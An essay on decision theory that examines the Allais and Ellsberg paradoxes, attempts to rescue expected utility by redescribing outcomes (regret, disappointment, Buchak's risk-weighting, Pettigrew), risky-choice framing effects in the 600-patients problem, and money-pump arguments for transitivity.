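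The sums are in millions of francs. In the first choice, the agent can take 100 for certain or a gamble that pays 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second, the agent chooses between a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.11 and one that pays 500 with probability 0.10, each paying nothing otherwise. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. The gamble in the first choice risks a guaranteed fortune, whereas in the second choice the agent will probably get nothing either way, and 500 is much more than 100.

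In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported similar choices in experiments, but Baccelli and Mongin stress that Allais meant to describe a rational person, not just an ordinary one.

### Why no utility function on money fits

Let u give the utility of each sum. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain 100 only if

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

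0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

The same person takes the chance of 500 only if

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which is the reverse of the condition for the first choice. No values of u(0), u(100) and u(500) satisfy both.

An urn with 100 numbered balls makes the structure easier to see.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
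|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Within each choice, the two options pay the same on balls 12–100, and the payoffs on balls 1–11 are the same in both choices. Savage's sure-thing principle requires an agent to ignore the part where the options agree, so anyone who takes the certain 100 should also take the 11% chance of 100. Allais thought it reasonable to give the extra 1% chance of nothing less weight in the second choice, where it raises the chance of nothing from 89% to 90%, than in the first, where it is the only chance of nothing.

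### Two kinds of nothing

Suppose nothing, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. The first gamble is then worth 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01, slightly more than the certain 100, so the agent should gamble both times. To defend an agent who doesn't, we can split "nothing" into two outcomes. Getting nothing in the first choice means having thrown away a certain fortune, while in the second there was no certainty to throw away. Let D be the utility of "nothing after giving up a certainty". The first gamble is now worth

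0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × D = 1.01 + 0.01D,

which is less than 1 only if D is less than −1. In the second choice, nothing is still worth 0, and the chance of 500 wins by 0.12 to 0.11. The agent now maximises expected utility in both.

This is a lot of disappointment, because the difference in utility between ordinary nothing and getting nothing in this way has to be larger than the difference between 100 million francs and ordinary nothing. The required D also depends on how much the agent values 500 million francs. If that amount has utility v, D must be below 11 − 10v. When v is 1.11, a D just below −0.1 is enough, but when v is 2, so that 500 million is twice as good as 100 million, D has to be below −9.

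Tversky concluded from such defences in 1975 that the axioms can be tested only under an intended interpretation of the outcomes. Without constraints, he wrote in a passage quoted by Baccelli and Mongin, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms". The Allais choices violate the sure-thing principle if the outcomes are sums of money, but not if the outcomes also include what the agent gave up. Anyone testing the axioms therefore has to say in advance what counts as the same outcome, and a failed test might mean only that they classified the outcomes wrongly.

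The finer list also creates a technical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sure-thing principle is plausible only if outcomes include things like having given up a certainty. But including them adds to the impossible acts that Savage's agent has to rank, such as one that gives "nothing after giving up a certainty" on ball 11 and "nothing, with no certainty on offer" on ball 12.

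### What would show that the agent minds so much

We could ask the agent, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that we would need to ask both whether the agent distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does and whether the agent then ranks them as the theorist does. An agent might easily tell us, "I would have regretted taking the gamble." But anticipated regret can influence a choice without making winning nothing in one gamble a different outcome from winning nothing in another. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the agent would even understand the theorist's table of outcomes.

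Further choices would help more. Nobody can choose between the two kinds of nothing, just as Maurice can't choose between his two ways of staying at home, but the agent can weigh a chance of either against money. Suppose we vary the chance of nothing in the first gamble, adjusting the chance of 100 to compensate, and the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the certain 100 when the chance of nothing is 0.8%. If 500 is worth 1.2, D is −1.5. We then offer a choice between the certain 100 and a simpler gamble that pays either 500 or nothing. With D at −1.5, the agent should accept a chance of nothing of up to about 7.4%. This limit doesn't depend on how much the agent values 500, because a larger v lowers D by enough to keep the limit the same. An agent who refuses the simpler gamble at 3%, or accepts it at 12%, does not give "nothing after giving up a certainty" a single fixed value.

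This is better than the £100 estimate of how much Maurice minds being a coward, which was bound to make him consistent. It still doesn't prove that a feeling is involved, because some agents might behave this way out of a policy of not risking secure gains, without expecting to feel worse if they lose. We could also watch how people react when they lose, but only the disappointment they expected can explain their choice, and they may have misjudged how bad losing would feel.

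### Three complaints about redescription

Baccelli and Mongin have three complaints about how theorists usually defend the axioms. The first is that the defence makes the sure-thing principle trivial. Once "nothing" on ball 11 counts as a different outcome in each choice, the two choices no longer differ only in what balls 12–100 pay. The principle then doesn't apply to the case, so it permits all four combinations of choices. Baccelli and Mongin want the principle, together with the first choice, to imply the second.

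They also object that redescriptions are often incomplete. If the agent regrets missing 100 on ball 11, then an agent who took the certain 100 should also feel regret when one of balls 1–10 comes up, since the gamble would have paid 500. If that regret lowers the utility of 100 by 0.1 on those balls, the certain option is worth 0.99, and D must be below −2 instead of −1.

Their third complaint is that redescription is isolated from the rest of decision theory. Economists have detailed theories of regret and disappointment, but people who write "with regret" next to an outcome rarely check whether any of these theories supports the label. Baccelli and Mongin consider this complaint the most important because resolving it might also resolve the other two. They develop each redescription with decision theorists' existing tools and accept it only if it overcomes the defects.

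### Regret loses the choices, disappointment loses the principle

Under the oldest theory of regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, the agent compares the options ball by ball. The regret on each ball is the highest utility available minus the utility of what the chosen option pays, and the agent takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. If nothing, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, the certain 100 has a largest regret of 0.2, on balls 1–10, and the first gamble has a largest regret of 1, on ball 11, so the agent takes the certain 100. But the regrets are the same in the second choice, so the agent also takes the 11% chance of 100, which is not what Allais recommended. The label "nothing without regret" has no basis here, because someone who chooses the chance of 500 and draws ball 11 has missed 100 in the second choice too.

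Baccelli and Mongin note that later criteria based on the same comparisons have the same result. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory of regret can fit the Allais choices, but only by assuming that each option has its own separate draw. With separate draws, someone who gets nothing from the first gamble has certainly missed 100, while someone who gets nothing from the chance of 500 would have had only an 11% chance of 100 from the other option. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) illustrates a more general theory with the Allais choices. In that theory, the utility of an outcome depends on what the other option would have given, and regret theory is a special case. An experimenter could test the regret explanation by drawing one ball from a single urn to decide both options and announcing its number. If people still chose as Allais recommended, regret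 about what the same ball would have given them under the other option could not be their reason.

Disappointment instead depends on comparing what an option pays with what the same option could have paid. In David Bell's theory, as Baccelli and Mongin simplify it, the agent loses some utility whenever the payment falls short of the option's average. The average is 139 for the first gamble and 50 for the chance of 500, so getting nothing falls short by 139 in the first and by 50 in the second. This does give a basis for treating getting nothing differently in the two gambles.

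Baccelli and Mongin combine this theory with a very cautious rule, which compares the worst result of each option, and conclude that the agent chooses as Allais recommended. That seems to be a slip. The worst result of the 11% chance of 100 falls only 11 short, compared with 50 for the chance of 500, so the rule ranks the chance of 100 higher. Averaging the results can give the choices Allais recommended. Suppose every shortfall lowers an outcome's value by 0.02, whatever its size. The first gamble is then worth 0.992, less than the certain 100, which is worth 1. In the second choice, the chance of 500 is worth 0.102 and the chance of 100 about 0.092. But nearly all the disappointment in the first gamble comes from balls 12–100, because 100 million is less than the average of 139 million. For such an agent, it is a mistake to attach disappointment only to "nothing".

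How disappointment grows with the shortfall also matters. If it grew with the square of the shortfall, no amount of it would produce both choices. *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes* (Laciana and Weber, 2008) derives restrictions of this kind for a model that includes both regret and disappointment. To fit the Allais choices, the correction to utility must have a positive second derivative for regret and a negative one for disappointment. Someone who explains the choices by these feelings is therefore also committed to a claim about how the feelings grow.

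Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails for Allais because it faces a dilemma. Theories that compare options ball by ball preserve the sure-thing principle but do not yield the Allais choices. Disappointment theory yields the choices but violates the principle, because it makes the value of an outcome on one ball depend on what the other balls would have paid.

The dilemma is strong against anyone who hoped to keep the principle for sums of money. But a defender can say that the disappointed agent maximises expected utility over outcomes such as "100 from a gamble that pays 139 on average". The principle is satisfied for such outcomes, but only because it never applies to them. So the second half of the dilemma seems to rest on the complaint about triviality, and it will not persuade people who don't share that complaint.

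### The verdicts on Sen and Ellsberg

Sen's example of the polite guest does a little better under Baccelli and Mongin's method, because Bossert and Suzumura's theory of norms provides the missing connection with decision theory. But the revised contraction property still holds only trivially, since the norm forbids the guest to take the larger of two pieces. The result is similar for the invitation to tea. Walter Bossert's 2001 theory treats "going to tea" as a set of possible outcomes, one in a house with cocaine and one in a house without. When the host offers cocaine, the set shrinks, so the second menu no longer contains the first.

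The best case for redescription is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow, but the agent doesn't know how many are black. Ellsberg's agent would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

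To resolve the paradox, we number the red ball 1 and the others 2 and 3. There are then two uncertainties: the colours of balls 2 and 3, which have four possible combinations, and the number of the ball drawn. In second-order expected utility theory, the agent calculates a bet's expected utility for each combination of colours, applies a curved function to each result, and averages the values. Suppose all the possibilities are equally likely, winning is worth 1, and the function is the square root. A bet on red has an expected utility of 1/3 whatever the colours, so it scores 0.577. A bet on black has an expected utility of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the colours, and scores 0.493. "Black or yellow" scores 0.816 and "red or yellow" 0.803. Baccelli and Mongin are fairly satisfied with this solution because it yields both of Ellsberg's preferences and the sure-thing principle still applies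 within each kind of uncertainty.

But the outcomes are still just winning and losing. The theorist has redescribed the uncertainty and changed the rule for combining utilities, so the success doesn't come from redescribing outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that theorists can't escape the paradoxes by redescription and must eventually decide whether to defend the principle or the preferences that violate it. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Mongin and Baccelli had already criticised Richard Bradley for largely endorsing the redescription strategy.

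Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, answers that the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want a model that predicts what people will buy, so they define utility on material goods, whereas philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals and use a utility function to represent everything the agent ultimately cares about. Any behaviour fits the philosophers' model, since one can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. Schwarz accepts this and opposes any substantial limit on redescription, including Broome's justifiers. On his view, if someone would pay to get one outcome rather than another, the two outcomes should have different utilities, even if the preference is irrational. He also denies that redescription is arbitrary, because a theorist can always take an outcome to be everything that would be the case if the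 agent chose the option.

This seems right about the model, but it doesn't settle what is true of a particular agent. If utility represents what the agent cares about, then someone who doesn't dread giving up a certainty does not have a utility of −1.5 for giving it up, even if that figure fits both choices.

### Buchak's rule for risk and Pettigrew's redescription

Buchak thinks that people can make the Allais choices without feeling differently about "nothing" in the two cases. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent has an attitude to risk as well as beliefs and utilities. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. In Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the example is Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². If nothing, 100 and 500 are worth 0, 1 and 1.3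 to Rhoda, the first gamble is worth

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.3 = 0.9831,

so she takes the certain 100. In the second choice, 0.10² × 1.3 = 0.013 beats 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so she takes the chance of 500. (If 500 were worth only 1.2, she would narrowly prefer the 11% chance of 100.)

Even this theory depends on how we describe the outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that it applies only when outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, and that it is then hard to reconcile with the usual Allais choices. Someone who takes 100 million francs for certain still doesn't know how their life will go, so the "certain" option, fully described, is a gamble too. Buchak has offered two replies, but Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both.

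Buchak's argument against redescribing Rhoda as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility is a dilemma. If we describe outcomes as finely as possible and put no limits on their utilities, too many interpretations fit. "Nothing from the first gamble" can result from only one act, so its utility doesn't affect the expected utility of any other act. Someone who values that gamble at 0.98 might assign a utility of 98 to getting nothing from it, and 0 to getting 100 or 500 from it. We can also assign the agent any probabilities we like, and we can infer nothing about the next choice from the last.

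Buchak argued that the results are inconsistent if we instead derive the new utilities from Rhoda's attitude to risk. The natural method is to multiply the utility of each outcome by a factor that depends on its place in the order from worst to best. But when two outcomes tie, nothing about Rhoda determines which to list first. In one example, two outcomes each have a utility of 5. One of them, which has a probability of 0.2, gets a new utility of 6 if we list it first and 5 if we list it second.

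Pettigrew (2015) defends the orthodox theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Part of his case is about accuracy. Suppose Rhoda can bet on heads or on tails, and either bet is worth 100 if she wins and 0 if she loses. She values each bet at 25, while someone who maximises expected utility values each at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors in Rhoda's two estimates add up to 6,250, and the other person's to 5,000. Buchak replies that this is a fact about the estimates taken together, and does not mean that Rhoda will choose an act that is worse than another however the coin lands.

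Pettigrew's redescription attaches utilities to pairs of an outcome and an act, such as "100 from the first gamble". He avoids the inconsistency by treating all outcomes with the same utility as a group. In the example with the tie, both tied outcomes get 5.5, whatever the order. He sets out the scheme in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), and explains there that it avoids the excess of interpretations because the utility of every pair depends on the utility of getting the same outcome for certain. If an agent's preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, they determine one probability function and, apart from the usual choice of zero and unit, one utility function of this kind. Buchak concedes that he has answered her original objection.

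She also objects that decision theory is about taking means to ends, and that pairing an outcome with an act mixes the two. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care how an outcome comes about. Following Bernard Williams, he says that it can be rational to think a death worse if one causes it oneself. We can start with the value of a death that someone else causes and adjust it to get the value of one we cause ourselves, and he thinks we can adjust the value of £50 in the same way when it comes from a risky act. This reply makes it plausible that an agent could value outcomes this way, but people who are averse to killing usually know that they are, and Rhoda may have no such attitude to how she gets her money.

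Buchak's remaining objection bears directly on what Rhoda prefers. Applying Pettigrew's scheme to the first Allais gamble gives the following utilities.

| | Nothing | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For certain | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| From the first gamble | 0 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| For certain, all lowered by 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| From the first gamble, after lowering | −1.99 | 0 | 0.03 |

Lowering all of Rhoda's utilities by 1 only moves the zero point, so her preferences between gambles stay the same. But it reverses her ranking of two detailed outcomes, so that she ranks 500 from the gamble above 100 from the gamble instead of below it. It also makes getting nothing from the gamble almost twice as bad as getting nothing for certain, where before it was no worse. Buchak finds similar reversals in Pettigrew's own example, the one with the tied outcomes. She argues that if there is a fact about how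 Rhoda ranks these detailed outcomes, Pettigrew's utilities can't track it. Pettigrew could fix the zero point by convention, but that wouldn't make it true that Rhoda dreads losing the gamble.

Rhoda's choices can distinguish her from an agent with one fixed dread of "nothing after giving up a certainty". Rhoda is indifferent between the certain 100 and the first gamble when the chance of nothing is about 0.15%. If the agent with the fixed dread were indifferent at the same point, she would refuse to exchange the certain 100 for a gamble between 500 and nothing if the chance of nothing were above 1.5%. Rhoda would accept that gamble up to about 12%. But no choice could distinguish Rhoda from Pettigrew's agent, whose utilities for the outcomes of each new gamble come from Rhoda's attitude to risk.

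## The 600 patients: preferences that change with the wording

Maurice can name a difference between his two ways of staying at home, and Pettigrew's agent can say which gamble the money came from. But people also change their choices when only the wording of the outcomes changes.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group, of 155, read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose C. Yet if 200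 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so C and D seem to be A and B in different words.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the two wordings to different people, so they did not show that any individual answered inconsistently. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently on the other form. A later Chinese experiment, reported in *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*, gave both wordings to the same 346 people. Of these, 191 chose the certain programme under "saved" and 93 chose it under "die", so at least 98 people must have switched.

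The effect is usually smaller than in 1981 but very reliable. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies close to the original, in which 63% chose the certain programme under "saved" and 41% under "die". *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports 66% and 37% for people in 42 countries.

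Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, and "die" suggests one at which everyone lives. Kühberger gives a typical estimate in which a gain of x is worth x to the power 0.88, and a loss of x hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. If we apply this to lives and leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, saving 200 people is worth 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so A has the higher value. Losing 400 people is worth −439 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −418, so D has the higher value.

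### One set of worlds, two descriptions

Most decision theorists think that people's preferences should not depend on how outcomes are described. This requirement is called extensionality, or description invariance. It is more basic than transitivity, which involves three options. If C and D are A and B under different descriptions, someone who prefers A to B and D to C prefers both A to B and B to A.

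A moderate Humean can accept extensionality, even though it forbids ranking "200 are saved" above "400 die" and so might look like one of Broome's requirements of indifference. If the two phrases describe the same outcome, a preference between them would be a preference for something over itself, and ruling that out does not determine which of two different things anyone should want.

Jeffrey's theory has extensionality built in. Its agents rank propositions, which theorists commonly identify with sets of possible worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A possible world is a way that everything could be, and the proposition that it rains is the set of worlds where it rains. Let S be the set of worlds in which the authorities adopt the certain programme and exactly 200 of the 600 people survive. These are also the worlds in which they adopt it and exactly 400 die. The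 theory assigns a desirability to S, not to the sentences that describe it, so both descriptions get the same number, and no choice of numbers can put A above B and C below D.

This treats agents as perfect at arithmetic. Seven times 86 is 602 in every possible world, so "the disease kills 602 people" and "the disease kills seven times 86 people" express the same proposition. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication could easily find one more alarming than the other. According to the review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one could soften the rule by counting two descriptions as different options if the agent can't recognise that they are equivalent. That would excuse people who are bad at multiplication, but not Tversky and Kahneman's students, who could presumably subtract 200 from 600 and see that their two descriptions were equivalent.

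A theorist could instead take the objects of preference to be sentences. A and C would then be different objects, and the students could rank them differently without contradicting themselves. But so could anyone whose choices changed with the wording. Extensionality would then place no constraint on preferences, just as transitivity places none when outcomes can be individuated as finely as we like.

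### "At least 200"

All this assumes that the students took the two forms to describe the same outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel doubts that they did. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015), he points out that numbers in ordinary language often set a minimum. A tenant with £1,200 in the bank can truthfully tell the landlord that they have £1,000 for the rent.

A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Suppose this reader expects the true number to be 50 higher in each case. Programme A would then save 250 people and programme C would save 150, while the gamble saves 200 on average under either wording. This reader would expect to save the most lives by choosing A on one form and D on the other.

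Mandel tested this in 2014 with a similar choice about 600 people in a war-torn region. After choosing, 64% of participants reported that they had read the number in the certain option as "at least" that many, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The wording affected the choices of those who had read "at least", but not of those who had read "exactly". In another condition, the certain option said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. Only 24% then read the number as a minimum, and when both options were described this fully, the wording did not affect people's choices.

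If Mandel is right, adding the word "exactly" should also remove the effect. In his own experiment it halved the gap between the two wordings, but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) note in *Exactly* that this reduction was not statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each condition, compared with Mandel's 38 or so, and found a strong effect with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs a classroom version with "exactly" every year and has always found the effect. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, reports Mandel's reply that the two sets of results do not differ significantly, and that Simmons and Nelson's participants, oddly, seemed to make little distinction between "exactly" and "at least".

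The best recent evidence comes from DeKay's (2026) *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. DeKay gave 1,697 American adults four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

| Share choosing the certain option | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, usual wording | 58% | 26% | 32 |
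| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| DeKay, usual wording | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| DeKay, both options described in full | 75% | 65% | 10 |

So the missing information seems to account for more than half, but not all, of DeKay's effect. Earlier studies with full descriptions were mostly small, which may be why they found no effect.

Differences in how people read the numbers probably don't explain the last ten points. Readers who take the numbers as maximums should show the opposite effect, because "at most 400 will die" is better news than "at most 200 will be saved". With the full description, 24% of Mandel's participants read "at least" and 17% read "at most". Even if all of them had switched, the two groups would have largely cancelled out, leaving a gap of about 7 points. These were different participants, so the comparison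 is rough. DeKay's explanation is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", and that people give it less weight. The certain option then seems mildly good in the "saved" wording and mildly bad in the "die" wording, although both versions contain the same facts.

DeKay also found that the effect reverses when the certain option mentions only the people whom the usual wording leaves out. When the option stated how many people would "not be saved", 35% of participants took the gamble. When it stated how many would "not die", 26% did. This is a problem for the view that the words "saved" and "die" alone cause the effect. It fits Mandel's view well, since at least 400 people not being saved is worse than at least 200 people not dying.

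People may also learn something about the options from a speaker's choice of words, much as the guest learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation probably means to be encouraging, while one who says that 10% die may be hinting at a concern. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* makes the related point that people who break a rational norm in a contrived experiment may still do well in their natural environment.

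Fisher asks whether readers are entitled to take 200 as a minimum. Tversky and Kahneman's instructions told students to assume that the figures were exact scientific estimates, which favours "exactly 200", and linguists disagree about whether number words are minimums by convention or only in some contexts. If "exactly" is the correct reading, the students made a mistake, but not the one Tversky and Kahneman attributed to them. Which reading is correct matters a great deal for whether the students were rational, but less for what they preferred. A student who wrongly takes 200 as a minimum has, like Romeo, a false belief about the options but consistent preferences.

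### Wanting something under one understanding of it

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued that people can want something when they understand it one way and not when they understand it another, even if they know it is the same thing. One of his examples comes from George Orwell's memories of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had gone to the front to shoot fascists, and an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature. On Schick's account, Orwell still believed the man was a fascist and still wanted to shoot fascists, but he no longer saw shooting this man as shooting a fascist.

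One could also explain Orwell's reluctance by individuating his options more finely. A man holding up his trousers is not about to attack anyone, and shooting him may be a different sort of act from shooting a man with a rifle. This explanation is harder to apply to another of Schick's cases, which the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes. A doctor operating on a murderer assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives". The doctor knows that the patient is the murderer, so both phrases describe the same outcome.

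Broome would count the outcomes here and ask whether a justifier distinguishes them. Schick counts one outcome that can be understood in several ways. According to the review, Bermúdez objected in 2009 that this leaves Schick's theory with no basis for criticising an agent's understandings. He also argued that extensionality follows from the expected utility principle, so anyone who gives up extensionality must also give up the usual axioms.

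Bermúdez has since defended some agents of this kind. In *Agamemnon and Climate Change* (2020), he calls preferences quasi-cyclical if someone prefers A to B and B to C despite knowing that A and C are the same outcome in two frames. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. He would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that to follow Artemis's will is to murder his daughter. Bermúdez thinks that a complex response can be rational in a situation this complex, and that we always choose between outcomes framed in a particular way. He does not defend the students in this way, most of whom hadn't noticed that the two descriptions were equivalent.

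Agamemnon's two descriptions differ in meaning more than "200 are saved" and "400 die" do. Artemis might have asked for a deer, so in some possible worlds he follows her will and murders nobody. Jeffrey's theory therefore treats the descriptions as two propositions, and Agamemnon may rank one above the other as long as he gives those worlds some probability. Once he is certain that Artemis will accept only Iphigenia, those worlds no longer count in the average that determines each proposition's desirability. The two propositions must then be equally desirable, so his preferences break the theory's rules.

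But it is doubtful that he has these preferences. He wants to obey the goddess and he wants his daughter to live, and either desire would settle the matter if he considered nothing else. In the play he asks himself which course is worse, which he would be unlikely to do if he had already ranked them. His behaviour can't show whether he has these preferences, because he makes only one decision, with both descriptions in mind, and nobody could present his daughter's death to him purely as an act of obedience.

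Bermúdez also needs to limit which reversals can be defended, because if outcomes in different frames are different objects of preference, anyone can defend any reversal by mentioning the frames. He requires that the situation call for more than one response. Applying this requirement takes a judgement about which situations do, and a moderate Humean has as much reason to reject that judgement as to reject Broome's justifiers.

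### When people see both wordings

A student who would choose A on one form and D on the other may have one stable preference that at least one of the forms failed to bring out. Or the student may have two preferences with different contents, because the forms meant different things to them. Or there may be no fact about which programme the student prefers until someone asks in particular words. These explanations predict different things about what happens when the student compares the two forms.

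If the student has a stable preference, comparing the two forms should help them find it. They should settle on one programme, whichever form came first, and give the same answer a month later. Tversky and Kahneman found a case that looks like this. They asked 150 people to choose between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and at the same time between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the certain loss, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better combination. The first group almost certainly preferred more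 money to less too.

If the forms mean different things to the student, comparing them may not change the student's choices. Someone who reads the numbers as minimums can keep choosing A and D and explain that A might save more people than C. That person should stop choosing both once the numbers are clearly exact. Mandel's first experiment supports this prediction. As Fisher describes it, participants answered both versions with unrelated tasks in between, and the wording had a large effect when the forms included "at least" and no significant effect when they included "exactly". A person like Schick's doctor would instead agree that the programmes are the same and still want A and D.

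If the student has no determinate preference, they should notice a conflict and want to remove it, but not know which choice to give up. Their final answer might then depend on something trivial, such as which form they read last.

Fisher cites four studies in which people who saw both wordings typically took them to be equivalent. So different readings can't be the whole explanation, unless people abandon those readings as soon as they compare the wordings. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people also wish their preferences did not depend on the wording, which counts against extending Schick's account to the disease problem. But people are often unsure how to resolve the conflict, and Tversky and Kahneman say it is not obvious which choice they should give up. They compare this to seeing two mountains whose relative height seems to change as you travel. You know that some of your impressions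 must be wrong, even if you can't tell which. But mountains have true heights, and Tversky and Kahneman doubt that someone who carefully asks "What do I really want?" will always end up with coherent preferences.

Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared when James Druckman used a neutral description, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". This doesn't show that people had a true preference all along, because a third wording could simply produce a third answer. The new wording also mentions both the saved and the dead, so it has no opposite version to compare it with. It would be more informative to let people compare the two original wordings in different orders, and then ask them again some weeks later.

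The uncertainty about what the student prefers may also be quite limited. On the prospect theory figures above, the student would take the gamble if it had more than a 38% chance of saving everyone when the form says "saved", and more than a 30% chance when it says "die". Outside the range from 30% to 38%, the wording makes no difference, so the student clearly prefers a 60% chance of saving everyone to saving 200 for certain. The one-third chance in the experiment falls inside that range. There, "prefers A to B" may be neither true nor false of the student, even though they would definitely choose A on one form and D on the other.

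Someone in this position still has to pick a programme. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that it can help to ask "What will I feel then?" instead of what one wants now, and to adopt the frame that best matches the later experience. They add that the frame sometimes affects the experience itself. A health official who chooses the certain programme might feel differently about it afterwards depending on whether they think of the 200 survivors or the 400 dead.

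## The trader who pays to go in a circle: whether breaking transitivity does harm

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, most people chose a pair of gambles that was $10 worse, whatever happened, than another pair they could have had. According to the money pump argument, circular preferences lead to the same kind of loss. If the argument works, people have a reason to obey transitivity even if the rule doesn't seem obvious to them. It may also seem to avoid disputes about description, since anyone can check how much money was lost.

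Suppose a trader has Maurice's three preferences: home (H) over Rome (R), Rome over mountaineering (M), and mountaineering over home. Each is strong enough that the trader would pay 1 to exchange the worse holiday for the better one. The trader starts with a booking for M and 10 in cash, and a dealer makes three offers.

| | Booking | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | M | 10 |
| After paying 1 for R | R | 9 |
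| After paying 1 for H | H | 8 |
| After paying 1 for M | M | 7 |

The trader has the original booking again but is 3 poorer, and the dealer can start over. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an early version from 1955, in which a dean charges a professor $20 for each swap among three job contracts. Each new contract has a better salary or more prestige than the last, but the professor ends up back with the first one and has lost $60.

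### The assumptions behind the pump

This version works only on a trader who doesn't look ahead. Someone who knows which offers are coming can reason backwards from the last one. If they held H at that point, they would pay for M. Accepting H at the second offer would therefore leave them with M and 7 in cash, which is worse than keeping R and 9. So the trader buys R and stops, having paid 1 for a holiday they prefer, and nobody has exploited them.

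*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) rearranges the offers so that this trader loses money too. The dealer first asks for a fee of 1 to go away and leave the trader with M. If the trader refuses, the dealer offers to swap M for H for free, and if the trader refuses that too, to swap M for R, also for free. The trader prefers R to M, so they would accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between H and R, and they would take H. That makes the first offer a choice between paying 1 to keep M and ending up with H, and the trader pays. They could have kept M for free by refusing all three offers.

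Each choice that this reasoning recommends would end the trading. Unlike an earlier money pump for people with foresight, the argument therefore doesn't depend on how the trader expects to behave after making an irrational choice.

Gustafsson sets out what the argument needs. In plainer terms, the assumptions are these.

| Assumption | What it means for the trader |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for M when walking away would leave the trader with M for free. |
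| Continuity | If the trader prefers M to H, they also prefer M at some small cost to H. |
| Backward induction | The trader predicts their own later choices and takes them into account. |
| Separability | Only the options that are still open matter to a choice. |
| Possibility | A dealer could make these offers in this order. |
| No luck | If preferences would force an irrational choice in one possible situation, they are irrational in all situations. |

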